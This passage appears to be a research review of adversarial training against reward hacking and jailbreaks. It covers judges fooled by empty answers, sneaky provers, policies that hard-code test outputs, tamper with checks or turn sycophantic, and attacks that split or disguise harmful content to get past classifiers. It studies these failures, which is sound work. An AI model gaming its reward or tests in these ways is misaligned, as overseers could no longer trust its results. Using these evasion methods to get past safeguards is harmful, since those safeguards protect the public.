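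They conclude that adversarial training mitigates reward hacking, and their evidence supports this within the length of their runs. Errors that the attacker never produced could have misled the policy as quickly as before, but they did not. Reward hacking started later, but this does not show that the large errors in the tail are gone, because the training curves could look the same if a few remained and were harder to find.

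Hong and colleagues also scored policies with a stronger reward model. The score levelled off in the second half of training when the policy was trained with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising when their penalty was used. In another experiment, the penalty made a policy's answers 39 per cent shorter and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4 to 9.0 per cent. The main benefit there was that the policy stopped gaining reward by writing longer answers.

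Tamber and colleagues used an AI judge to compare policies of 8 billion parameters. At the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained on a strongly hardened reward model won 46.5 per cent of comparisons against the policy trained on the ordinary one, and lost 42.5 per cent. At the stronger penalty, it won 45.8 per cent and lost 38.9 per cent. These differences are small but statistically significant. Policies trained on the hardened reward models also stayed closer to the base policy, measured by KL divergence per token.

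They take this to mean that the hardened reward models are harder to exploit. The test results support this over the simpler explanation that those models were just more accurate. The strongly hardened model scored 67.1 per cent on ordinary benchmarks, against 66.9 for the ordinary one, and had a slightly worse loss on held-out preference pairs, but it still produced the better policy. However, the ordinary reward model did not lead to a collapse. Its policy beat the untrained chat model by 55.5 to 39.2 per cent at the weaker penalty. The comparison therefore shows less harm from errors over one pass through the training prompts, but not when serious reward hacking would have begun. A lower KL divergence could also mean that the hardened reward model gave the policy less to learn from.

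Pathmanathan and Huang found that REFORM kept the quality of answers selected by best-of-16 about the same or slightly improved it. A sample of 16 answers rarely includes an error that occurs once in 1,000, so this result mainly shows that the repair did no harm.

The experiments that use a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value come closest to providing the data needed to test tail class. Researchers can subtract true value from score for every output in these experiments, so they could plot the tail function before and after adversarial training. Bukharin and colleagues instead report how many attacks pass a fixed threshold and how the average true value changes during training, which reveal weight and onset. Such a plot would still be imperfect because the stronger reward model has errors of its own, and any flaw it shares with the smaller one would count as true value.

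## What happens to AI judges and verifiers that are attacked and retrained over several rounds?

After two rounds of Adv-RM, a newly trained attacker could no longer fool the reward model, but this result covers only two rounds and one kind of attacker. Evaluators of mathematics can go through many more rounds because the problems have known answers, so a program can label each attack without a human grader.

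### Judges that accept empty answers

Some judges fail with almost no attack. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report noticing this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, usually a stock phrase that introduces a solution without giving one, but the judge kept rewarding them.

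Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses of this kind on five sets of questions. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and others were short opening phrases. None answers the question, so every acceptance is an error. The table gives the share that each judge accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
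| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The untrained judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because language models rarely answer a question with only a punctuation mark. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance). The flaw adds almost no weight to the tail under the base policy, but a policy that learns one such answer can get the reward on most questions.

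To repair a judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had a language model answer them. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which typically restates the task, and labelled that sentence as an incorrect answer. None of the ten test responses was among these sentences.

The judge trained this way accepted almost none of the empty responses, and its agreement with human graders barely changed. Most of the improvement came from training on the ordinary graded answers, which had already cut false acceptances from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent. The truncated answers helped most on open-ended questions, where they reduced the rate from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. A larger judge with the same training still had a rate of 3.6 per cent on those questions.

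A policy in training would search for new responses of this kind, and they can be easy to find, at least when the judge hasn't had the extra training. One phrase, chosen because it was close in meaning to a known trigger, fooled GPT-4o on 16 per cent of grade-school problems.

Letting a judge reason before its verdict did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict. The average rate of false acceptance rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the answer and reference, worked better. On grade-school problems, this cut the larger model's rate from 87.6 per cent to zero. On open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

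### Several rounds against a deceptive prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran a longer contest at OpenAI, on grade-school word problems with known answers. A large language model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores them. One round goes as follows:

1. Train a verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. The solutions come from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
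2. Train a prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. A prompt tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture for the next verifier.

Every round restarts both models from the same weights and uses the same number of solutions per problem. A later verifier is therefore trained on more varied attacks, but not on more data.

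Kirchner and colleagues analyze an ideal version of this game, in which the verifier moves first, every prover then responds as well as possible, and a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They prove that in an equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right, the verifier always accepts its solutions, and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted, so the right-hand tail would be empty. Neural networks don't meet these assumptions, and training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

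To measure progress, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that were always sneaky. They counted the training steps a prover needed before 95 per cent of its solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. In another attack, they trained the prover only to maximise its score, and counted the attack as successful once fewer than 20 per cent of its solutions were correct.

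The number of steps an attack needed to succeed generally rose over five rounds. Attacks on verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power succeeded in the first round, before the verifiers had seen any deceptive solutions, but none succeeded within 8,000 steps in later rounds. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until the fourth retraining. Later verifiers were also better at picking a right solution out of many when half were wrong, so they had not merely learned to recognise the sneaky prover.

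These results show a later onset, up to the 8,000 steps the researchers allowed, and they depended on how the attacker was rewarded. In the main version, any solution that the verifier scored below average earned a penalty, even if it suited the prover's role. In an alternative version, a solution that didn't suit the role earned a fixed penalty, and everything else earned its score. Under the alternative, attacks on successive verifiers became faster from the first round to the third, and slowed only from the fifth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by their style without checking the mathematics. Any adversarial training that takes its good and bad examples from different sources runs this risk.

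A third version came closest to ordinary training against a reward model. The prover was not assigned a role and maximised the verifier's score until its accuracy collapsed. Its solutions then went into the next verifier's training data. The collapse generally came later with each round, though one size of verifier got worse in some rounds. Robustness to the two kinds of sneaky prover improved only sometimes.

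The relative size of the models mattered too. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust under the main version of the game, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen training settings could also explain both results.

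The method needs known answers to identify which solutions are wrong when training the sneaky prover and the next verifier. Kirchner and colleagues hope that the trained verifiers will generalise to subjects without known answers, but they did not test this.

### Verifiers that score single steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This should make it harder to fool, since a wrong argument has to pass several checks. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models by altering existing solutions. Rewording a solution changed its score, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.05 on average. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 with a Qwen model but by only 0.15 with a Skywork model.

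Under the Qwen model, many corrupted solutions lost their whole score, while many others lost almost nothing. A search for high scores would keep solutions from the second group, so the average penalty is a poor guide to what the search would find. *EST-PRM* (2026) also found that weaknesses differ between models. It altered 4,687 solutions in ways that did not affect their correctness. Two of the five models tested were most sensitive to position, and two others to extra steps.

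Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy on competition mathematics, using only a process reward model for reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy solved at most 4 per cent of the problems. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same stock opening sentence, much like the responses that fooled the judges.

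The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step. The model therefore failed more completely under training, even though it penalized false assumptions more severely and a direct search for score-raising tokens had not worked against it.

On new problems, the policy trained on the smaller Skywork model scored 0.641, against 0.246 for the untrained policy. Rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the score to 0.472, so 43 per cent of the gain came from style. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores. The two models differ in size, but the comparison suggests that a model insensitive to style on ordinary text may still be sensitive to it on text that a policy has optimised.

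This was a hard test because the policy could solve almost none of the problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If a policy solves half its problems, about 1 per cent of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it solves one in 100, about half of the rewarded answers are wrong. The same verifier can therefore be adequate on easy problems and useless on the hardest ones, where developers most want the policy to improve.

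In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a process reward model against an attacker called the *generator*. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to turn it into an incorrect one that the reward model accepts. Its reward is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program determines whether the step is still correct by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. The two models take turns, with five training updates each. Half the reward model's training examples are correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier generators, so that the reward model can still detect old attacks.

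Juneja and colleagues used the resulting process reward model to guide four language models through five mathematics tests. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, although the simple average of their individual results is 2.3. The gains came on less familiar problems, with none on the test closest to the training data. This pattern would fit with the attacks having taught the reward model something general.

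The new reward model also worked for reinforcement learning. A policy trained on it solved 86.8 per cent of the problems in one standard test, while a policy trained on the earlier process reward model solved 83.0 per cent and one rewarded only for correct final answers solved 80.0 per cent. Reward hacking evidently did not ruin that run. But these scores measure accuracy and don't measure how much searching a new attacker would need.

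### Rarer errors or different ones?

In both contests the attacker's errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues found that early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single mistake in turning words into an equation. GPT-4 rated the average passage of a wrong solution as more valid in later rounds, though it still gave the worst passage a very low rating. In a dice problem, Juneja and colleagues' generator first miscounted the odd faces and later used an unweighted average of probabilities where a weighted one was needed.

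When errors become subtler, the gap between a solution's score and its true value does not shrink. If only the final answer matters, a wrong solution is worth 0 however plausible it looks, so accepting it is as large an error as before. Subtler errors may also be harder for people to notice. Human graders with little time recognised fewer of the later sneaky solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

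In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues attacked a policy and its reward model together and measured how much rarer failures became after retraining both. A separate language model combined elements from a fixed list into harmful requests and wrote a safe and a harmful reply to each. An attempt exposed a failure if the policy replied harmfully, the reward model scored a harmful reply highly, or both. Of about 4,000 attempts, 63.5 per cent exposed a failure. They retrained the reward model on the failures it had missed, then used it to train the policy. In a second round of attacks, 4.3 per cent of attempts exposed a failure.

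For this attacker, failures became about fifteen times rarer. This rate combines failures of the policy with those of the reward model, so it doesn't measure how much the evaluator itself improved. Repairing the evaluator seems to have helped the policy, though. Liang and colleagues found that the policy replied safely to 86 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests when trained on the unrepaired reward model, compared with 95 per cent after the full repair. The full repair also used more attack data, which may explain part of the difference.

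The remaining failures were different, often involving complicated reasoning or ambiguous requests. Liang and colleagues argue that removing them would make the model refuse too many harmless requests. In one experiment, they left out the training data that discourages needless refusals. Safe replies on one test rose from 97 to 99 per cent, but wrongful refusals rose from 10 to 19 per cent, as over-scoring of harmful replies gave way to under-scoring of helpful ones.

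When an evaluator fails in a different way after retraining, the flaw may have been there before. In Go, the later attacks also worked against earlier versions of KataGo. Testing later attacks on earlier versions of mathematics verifiers and reward models would help show whether their flaws are also old. Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that attackers find the easiest flaws first, and find the subtle ones once training has removed the obvious ones.

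Some flaws can survive every round because the attacker never produces the errors that would expose them. Juneja and colleagues found that their reward model still accepted solutions that apply a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using a test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate. They suspect that the generator struggles to write such errors. Liang and colleagues note that their list may miss dangers in long conversations and doesn't cover targeted attacks with strings of tokens.

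### A second evaluator beside the first

A developer can also leave the flawed reward model unchanged and train a second evaluator to detect when a policy is exploiting it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* uses a small network, called the *auditor*, for this. The auditor takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuinely good. It is trained against a *hacker*, a policy rewarded with the reward model's score U plus a multiple of log A. The hacker therefore has to find answers that raise U while keeping A high.

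The auditor's good examples are answers that people preferred. Its bad examples are hacker answers that outscore the preferred answer but whose internal representation points in a different direction. The auditor also keeps training on old attacks that it failed to detect. Once the contest is over, an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward

U · A^γ,

where γ is 2 or 3. In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model gave almost the same average score to both, 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4 per cent.

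The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. An answer counts as sycophantic if it drops a correct claim when the user disagrees. A program counts as gaming its tests if it hard-codes the expected outputs or tampers with the checks.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
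| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model in the fourth row was trained on attacks from the same hacker as the auditor, so the auditor's advantage must come from how it uses those attacks. The researchers argue that retraining is a single repair that a policy can eventually get around, while the auditor acts throughout training. But the auditor, like the retrained reward model, is frozen while the policy trains, so its advantage may instead come from its access to the internal representation, which separates good answers from exploits much better than the score does.

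Coding was the hardest case. The reward model scored 303 exploits and only 2 genuine solutions above 0.85. The auditor misclassified about 5 per cent of answers in each group. At that rate it would pass around 16 of the exploits along with the 2 good answers, so its error rate has to fall as a search concentrates on exploits. Even with the auditor, the policy gamed its tests nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

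Exploits spread between tasks more readily than the defence did. A hacker trained only to game coding tests gave sycophantic answers 58.7 per cent of the time, up from 36.2 per cent, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy. An auditor trained on sycophancy could detect answers padded for length, and one trained on padding could detect sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, the auditor trained on sycophancy cut the policy's average answer from 347 to 178 tokens, but lowered test gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent. Training the auditor on all three problems lowered gaming to 21.4 per cent.

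For code, a developer can sometimes repair the grader itself by preventing the policy from editing the tests or seeing the expected outputs. Each repair completely removes one source of errors, as a change of tail class requires, whereas the auditor only reduces what the policy gains from exploits. Even with these repairs, wrong programs can still pass when the tests are incomplete.

### When the policy changes between rounds

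The tail of an evaluator's errors changes as the policy it scores is trained. Suppose a flaw in the evaluator affects one output in 100,000, and those outputs get the highest scores. A developer picks the best of 64 outputs for each prompt and trains a new policy to imitate the winners. The flaw then affects 64 in 100,000 of the new policy's outputs. If the developer repeats this with the same evaluator, the flaw affects 4 per cent of outputs after the second round and 93 per cent after the third.

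Retraining the evaluator between rounds therefore has to make the flaw about 64 times rarer each time just to keep it equally common in the policy's outputs. A limit on KL divergence from the *previous* policy would not reveal the problem, because each round moves the policy by only 3.2 nats, even though after three rounds it is 11.5 nats from the original policy.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied whether repeatedly retraining a reward model cures reward hacking, postpones it or only replaces one form with another. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a large reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better one. The researchers then trained a small reward model on these choices and optimised the policy against it.

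Reward hacking became less severe over the rounds, and the large reward model gave the policies higher scores. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds. A small amount of hacking remained after four, whatever choices the researchers made. This looks more like errors becoming rarer than an endless cycle of new ones, although four rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle. The models were also very small. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained on had at most 160 million.

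The two choices that mattered most were the reward model's training data and the policy's starting point. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. The contests with provers and generators also mix old attacks with new ones for the same reason. Restarting from the original policy in every round was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early reward hacking. Restarting prevents the build-up in the example with 64 outputs, but it also discards whatever the policy had learned.

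Another drawback of updating the reward model and the policy together is that the reward model keeps changing while the policy is optimised against it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) avoids this by separating the two stages. It first trains the reward model to give low scores to answers selected by rejection sampling, which draws several answers from an initial policy and keeps some of them according to their scores. It then optimises the final policy, possibly without a KL penalty. The attacker in the first stage can only select from what the initial policy writes, so it will rarely find an error that occurs once in a million answers. Without a KL penalty, the final policy can move far enough from the initial one to make such an error common.

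## What do text classifiers hardened by red-teaming show?

A safety classifier's attackers are often people, who can reword a harmful request until one version gets through. A yes/no error has no size, so the useful measure of the tail is the number of attempts an attacker needs to cause one.

### A power law for yes/no errors

If each attempt at a particular harmful request succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. But p varies between requests, and when p is very small, even a long series of attempts is likely to fail. The average of this probability over all requests can therefore fall much more slowly.

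Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove how slowly. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls like N^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the number of attempts implies a density of this form. (The theorems concern the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the unbroken share once that share is small.)

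For example, if p has density b·p^(b−1) between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is approximately Γ(1 + b)·N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. With b = 0.5, Γ(1 + b) is 0.89, so about 9 per cent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. The table compares this invented classifier with three improved versions.

| Share of requests still unbroken | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
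|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, b = 0.5 | 67% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Every chance of success divided by ten | 97% | 28% | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Exponent lowered to b = 0.25 | 80% | 29% | 9% | 2.9% |
| One request in five fully repaired | 73% | 27% | 21% | 20% |

The three improvements would look almost the same in a test that stopped at 100 attempts, but they differ greatly against a persistent attacker. Dividing every chance of success by ten leaves the exponent unchanged, so an attacker can make up for it with about ten times as many attempts. Lowering the exponent keeps helping as the number of attempts grows. Only requests that the developer has fully repaired, so that p is zero, withstand any number of attempts.

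A slow power law is good for the defender here because it means many requests still fail after many attempts, whereas heavy-tailed errors in a reward model are bad for its developer. Schaeffer and colleagues examined data from repeated attacks on 159 harmful prompts and found power laws for several leading models of 2024. The exception was a small Llama 3 model. Its share of unbroken prompts fell faster than any power law because attackers broke every prompt within their budget.

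These attacks targeted language models rather than separate classifiers, and each attempt was independent. A person who learns from failed attempts raises p, so the power law may underestimate how often such an attacker succeeds. The distribution of p near zero is also hard to measure, because after 10,000 failed attempts a request with p = 10⁻⁶ looks the same as one with p = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution and extend it to chances too small to observe. Like the earlier forecasts of rare behaviour, their estimate depends on assuming the right shape.

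### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research measured how long people took to find a text that fooled their injury classifier. Contractors working without help took 20 minutes on average with the original classifier and 44 minutes with the one trained on all three rounds of attacks. With the tool that suggested word changes, they took 13 and 26 minutes.

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure. Without the tool, the 95 per cent interval for the increase runs from 1.5-fold to 3.5-fold. If training simply halved every chance of success and b were 0.5, the share of texts still unbroken after a long attack would rise by about two fifths. Attackers could cancel this modest change in tail weight by working twice as long.

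Performance on ordinary texts did not change. Among about 100,000 of them, 2,447 described an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. But the test was too small to reliably detect even a halving of this miss rate, which would take more than 2 million labelled texts.

Both classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the harmless texts. This did little harm because the story generator could write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user can't work around the error as easily.

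Ziegler and colleagues also tried each set of attacks on every version of the classifier, a check that has not yet been run on the mathematics verifiers. Attacks that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. As in Go, most of the remaining flaws predated the adversarial training.

The researchers had hoped for a classifier that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell. They later said that they had fallen well short of this and that their first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one of them took about 40 minutes to write an unmistakably violent text that the final classifier rated 0.1 per cent likely to describe an injury.

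The classifier had also learned little from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent instead of the very cautious one, it let through more than 99 per cent of the held-out attacks written with the tool, although most of them described injuries. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag text in the contractors' typical style. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases and reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Better choices might have given better results, so the researchers did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails.

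### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers have a narrower purpose than Redwood's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aim to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are attack strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all of an attacker's questions in some dangerous field. They reason that a dangerous project has many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be only 0.6 per cent. Real steps are not independent, and attackers can try again, so this example probably overstates how well the defence works.

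The "constitution" lists, in plain language, permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and automatic transformations then reword, translate and disguise them. Another model invents attacks based on descriptions of known ones, and these attacks also go into the training data. One resulting classifier screens what the user writes. A second reads the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

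To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

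None of the 113 reports that testers submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When success required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no tester succeeded on more than six across all their reports. One report that at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak relied on a programming error that kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

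Testers succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30. Variation of this kind produces a power law, but ten questions are far too few to estimate the exponent. Sharma and colleagues also think many of the partial successes exaggerate the danger. The automatic grader was apparently easier to fool than the classifiers. Some testers got long, rambling answers that happened to score points, and others softened the question until the answer was of little use.

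### The price in refusals

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. Lowering the threshold for blocking text can make any classifier more robust to attacks, but it replaces over-scoring of harmful outputs with under-scoring of harmless ones. An attack success rate therefore means little without the refusal rate.

A later version was trained on many more examples of harmless content and used adjusted thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, although the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. It added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Against automated attacks that differed from those in its training data, it cut the success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

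This version looks much more practical, but the testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of those attacks, classifiers trained in the newer way did even better than the prototype and refused only about 1.7 per cent of traffic. They caution that the testers had not designed the attacks for the newer classifiers. As the Go experiments showed, a system that withstands old attacks can still fail against updated ones.

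### The second generation

In further tests, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past its first generation of classifiers (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). One breaks harmful content into harmless-looking pieces, and the other disguises the answer so that it seems innocent to a classifier that cannot see the question.

These attacks also made the protected model less capable. Its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and to 32 per cent with another. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive a poor answer. But Cunningham and colleagues worry that someone could find another attack that reduces the model's capability less, because the two attacks differed so much in their effect.

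To fix this, they used an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates each answer together with the question. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. The final system replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula that computes a score from the protected model's internal activations. When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

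A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got the protected model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
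| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The conference abstract and the longer version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* give different headline figures because the figures are for different systems. The abstract describes the two-stage system, which has a refusal rate of 0.036 per cent and uses 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The longer version adds the system with the probe, which has a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent and uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Adding the probe therefore saved a lot of compute but did not reduce refusals further.

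Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final refusal rate 87 per cent lower than the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent. That is only about a third lower than the first-generation design's rate in the new tests, which was 0.073 per cent. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be even lower.

Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer systems. If the final system were no more robust than the two-stage one, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about half the time. At the first generation's rate, they would have done so about 12 per cent of the time. Across the three newer systems, they found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is less than half the first generation's rate and somewhat better evidence of progress. The tests also differed in their questions and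 rewards.

The results on universal jailbreaks are clearer. Testers found four attacks on the first-generation design that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and each took 27 hours to find on average. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

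No attack in the bounty programme got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort. The failure of many bounty hunters is therefore weak evidence about what a more skilled or better-equipped attacker could do. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

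The probe is also encouraging because its scores on attacks were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than using either alone, as expected when an ensemble's members make different errors. The reported gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose each member's weight using the same attacks on which they measured the gain.

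### When attackers and defenders both spend more

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied how much compute attackers and defenders used in tasks such as recognising spam and harmful replies. Their classifiers had between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters. Their main attacks added a short string of tokens to a text, then changed or extended that string step by step to make the classifier misclassify the text.

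In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current classifier, added 200 new examples to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent in five rounds. More rounds brought it below 5 per cent for every model size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

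This robustness also seems to take fairly little compute. For the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the compute used to train the model originally succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training with ten times the compute of one such attack lowered the attack's success rate to less than 10 per cent. The developer does this training only once, while the attacker has to spend compute on every text.

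But the success rate kept rising smoothly as attackers used more compute, both before and after adversarial training. When a developer doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute to achieve a 2 per cent success rate, but less than twice as much. If the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the developer's, for example, the developer would have to use 100 times as much compute to make the attacker use ten times as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size in the study.

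The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than small ones, though more compute, and the compute needed to attack them rose relative to the compute needed to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. Without adversarial training, however, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks on chat models by the compute they use, finds that the benefits of size depend on the type of attack.

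The experiments also show that the remaining errors depended on where the attacker put the string. Training on attacks at the end of a text gave good protection against a weaker attack in the same place. When the string came nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept much less. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness. Training had made errors much rarer when the string was at the end, but an attacker could still cause them by moving it to the beginning, even though its position made no difference to what the text meant.

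### Learning from attacks after they happen

A developer who cannot anticipate every attack can try to repair the classifier soon after each new attack appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six known attack strategies. They took one successful example of each, had a language model write about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, and trained an input classifier on these attacks and harmless requests.

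Attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks that used modified strategies the classifier had not seen succeeded about 1/15 as often. This is strong transfer from a single example, but the modified attacks still kept about 16 times as large a share of their original success rate as the repeated ones. None of the tests involved an entirely new strategy.

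The number of generated attacks mattered a great deal, more than the ability of the model that wrote them. Refusals of harmless requests barely increased. Peng and colleagues point out that this is probably partly because they trained the classifier on the same collection of harmless requests that they used to measure refusals.

In the power-law picture, a rapid response is meant to reduce p for a whole family of attacks as soon as one member succeeds. This helps less when one success is enough to cause the harm, and it requires the developer to notice the success. Peng and colleagues assume that a later review can recognise harmful answers, which would be hard if an attacker has disguised them. The method is most promising against people who need many answers over several days, which is also the kind of misuse that the work on universal jailbreaks addresses.

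### Safeguards at the end of 2026

The best safeguards now withstand independent testers for much longer. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some attack. The underlying report, from December 2025, draws on two years of government-led testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

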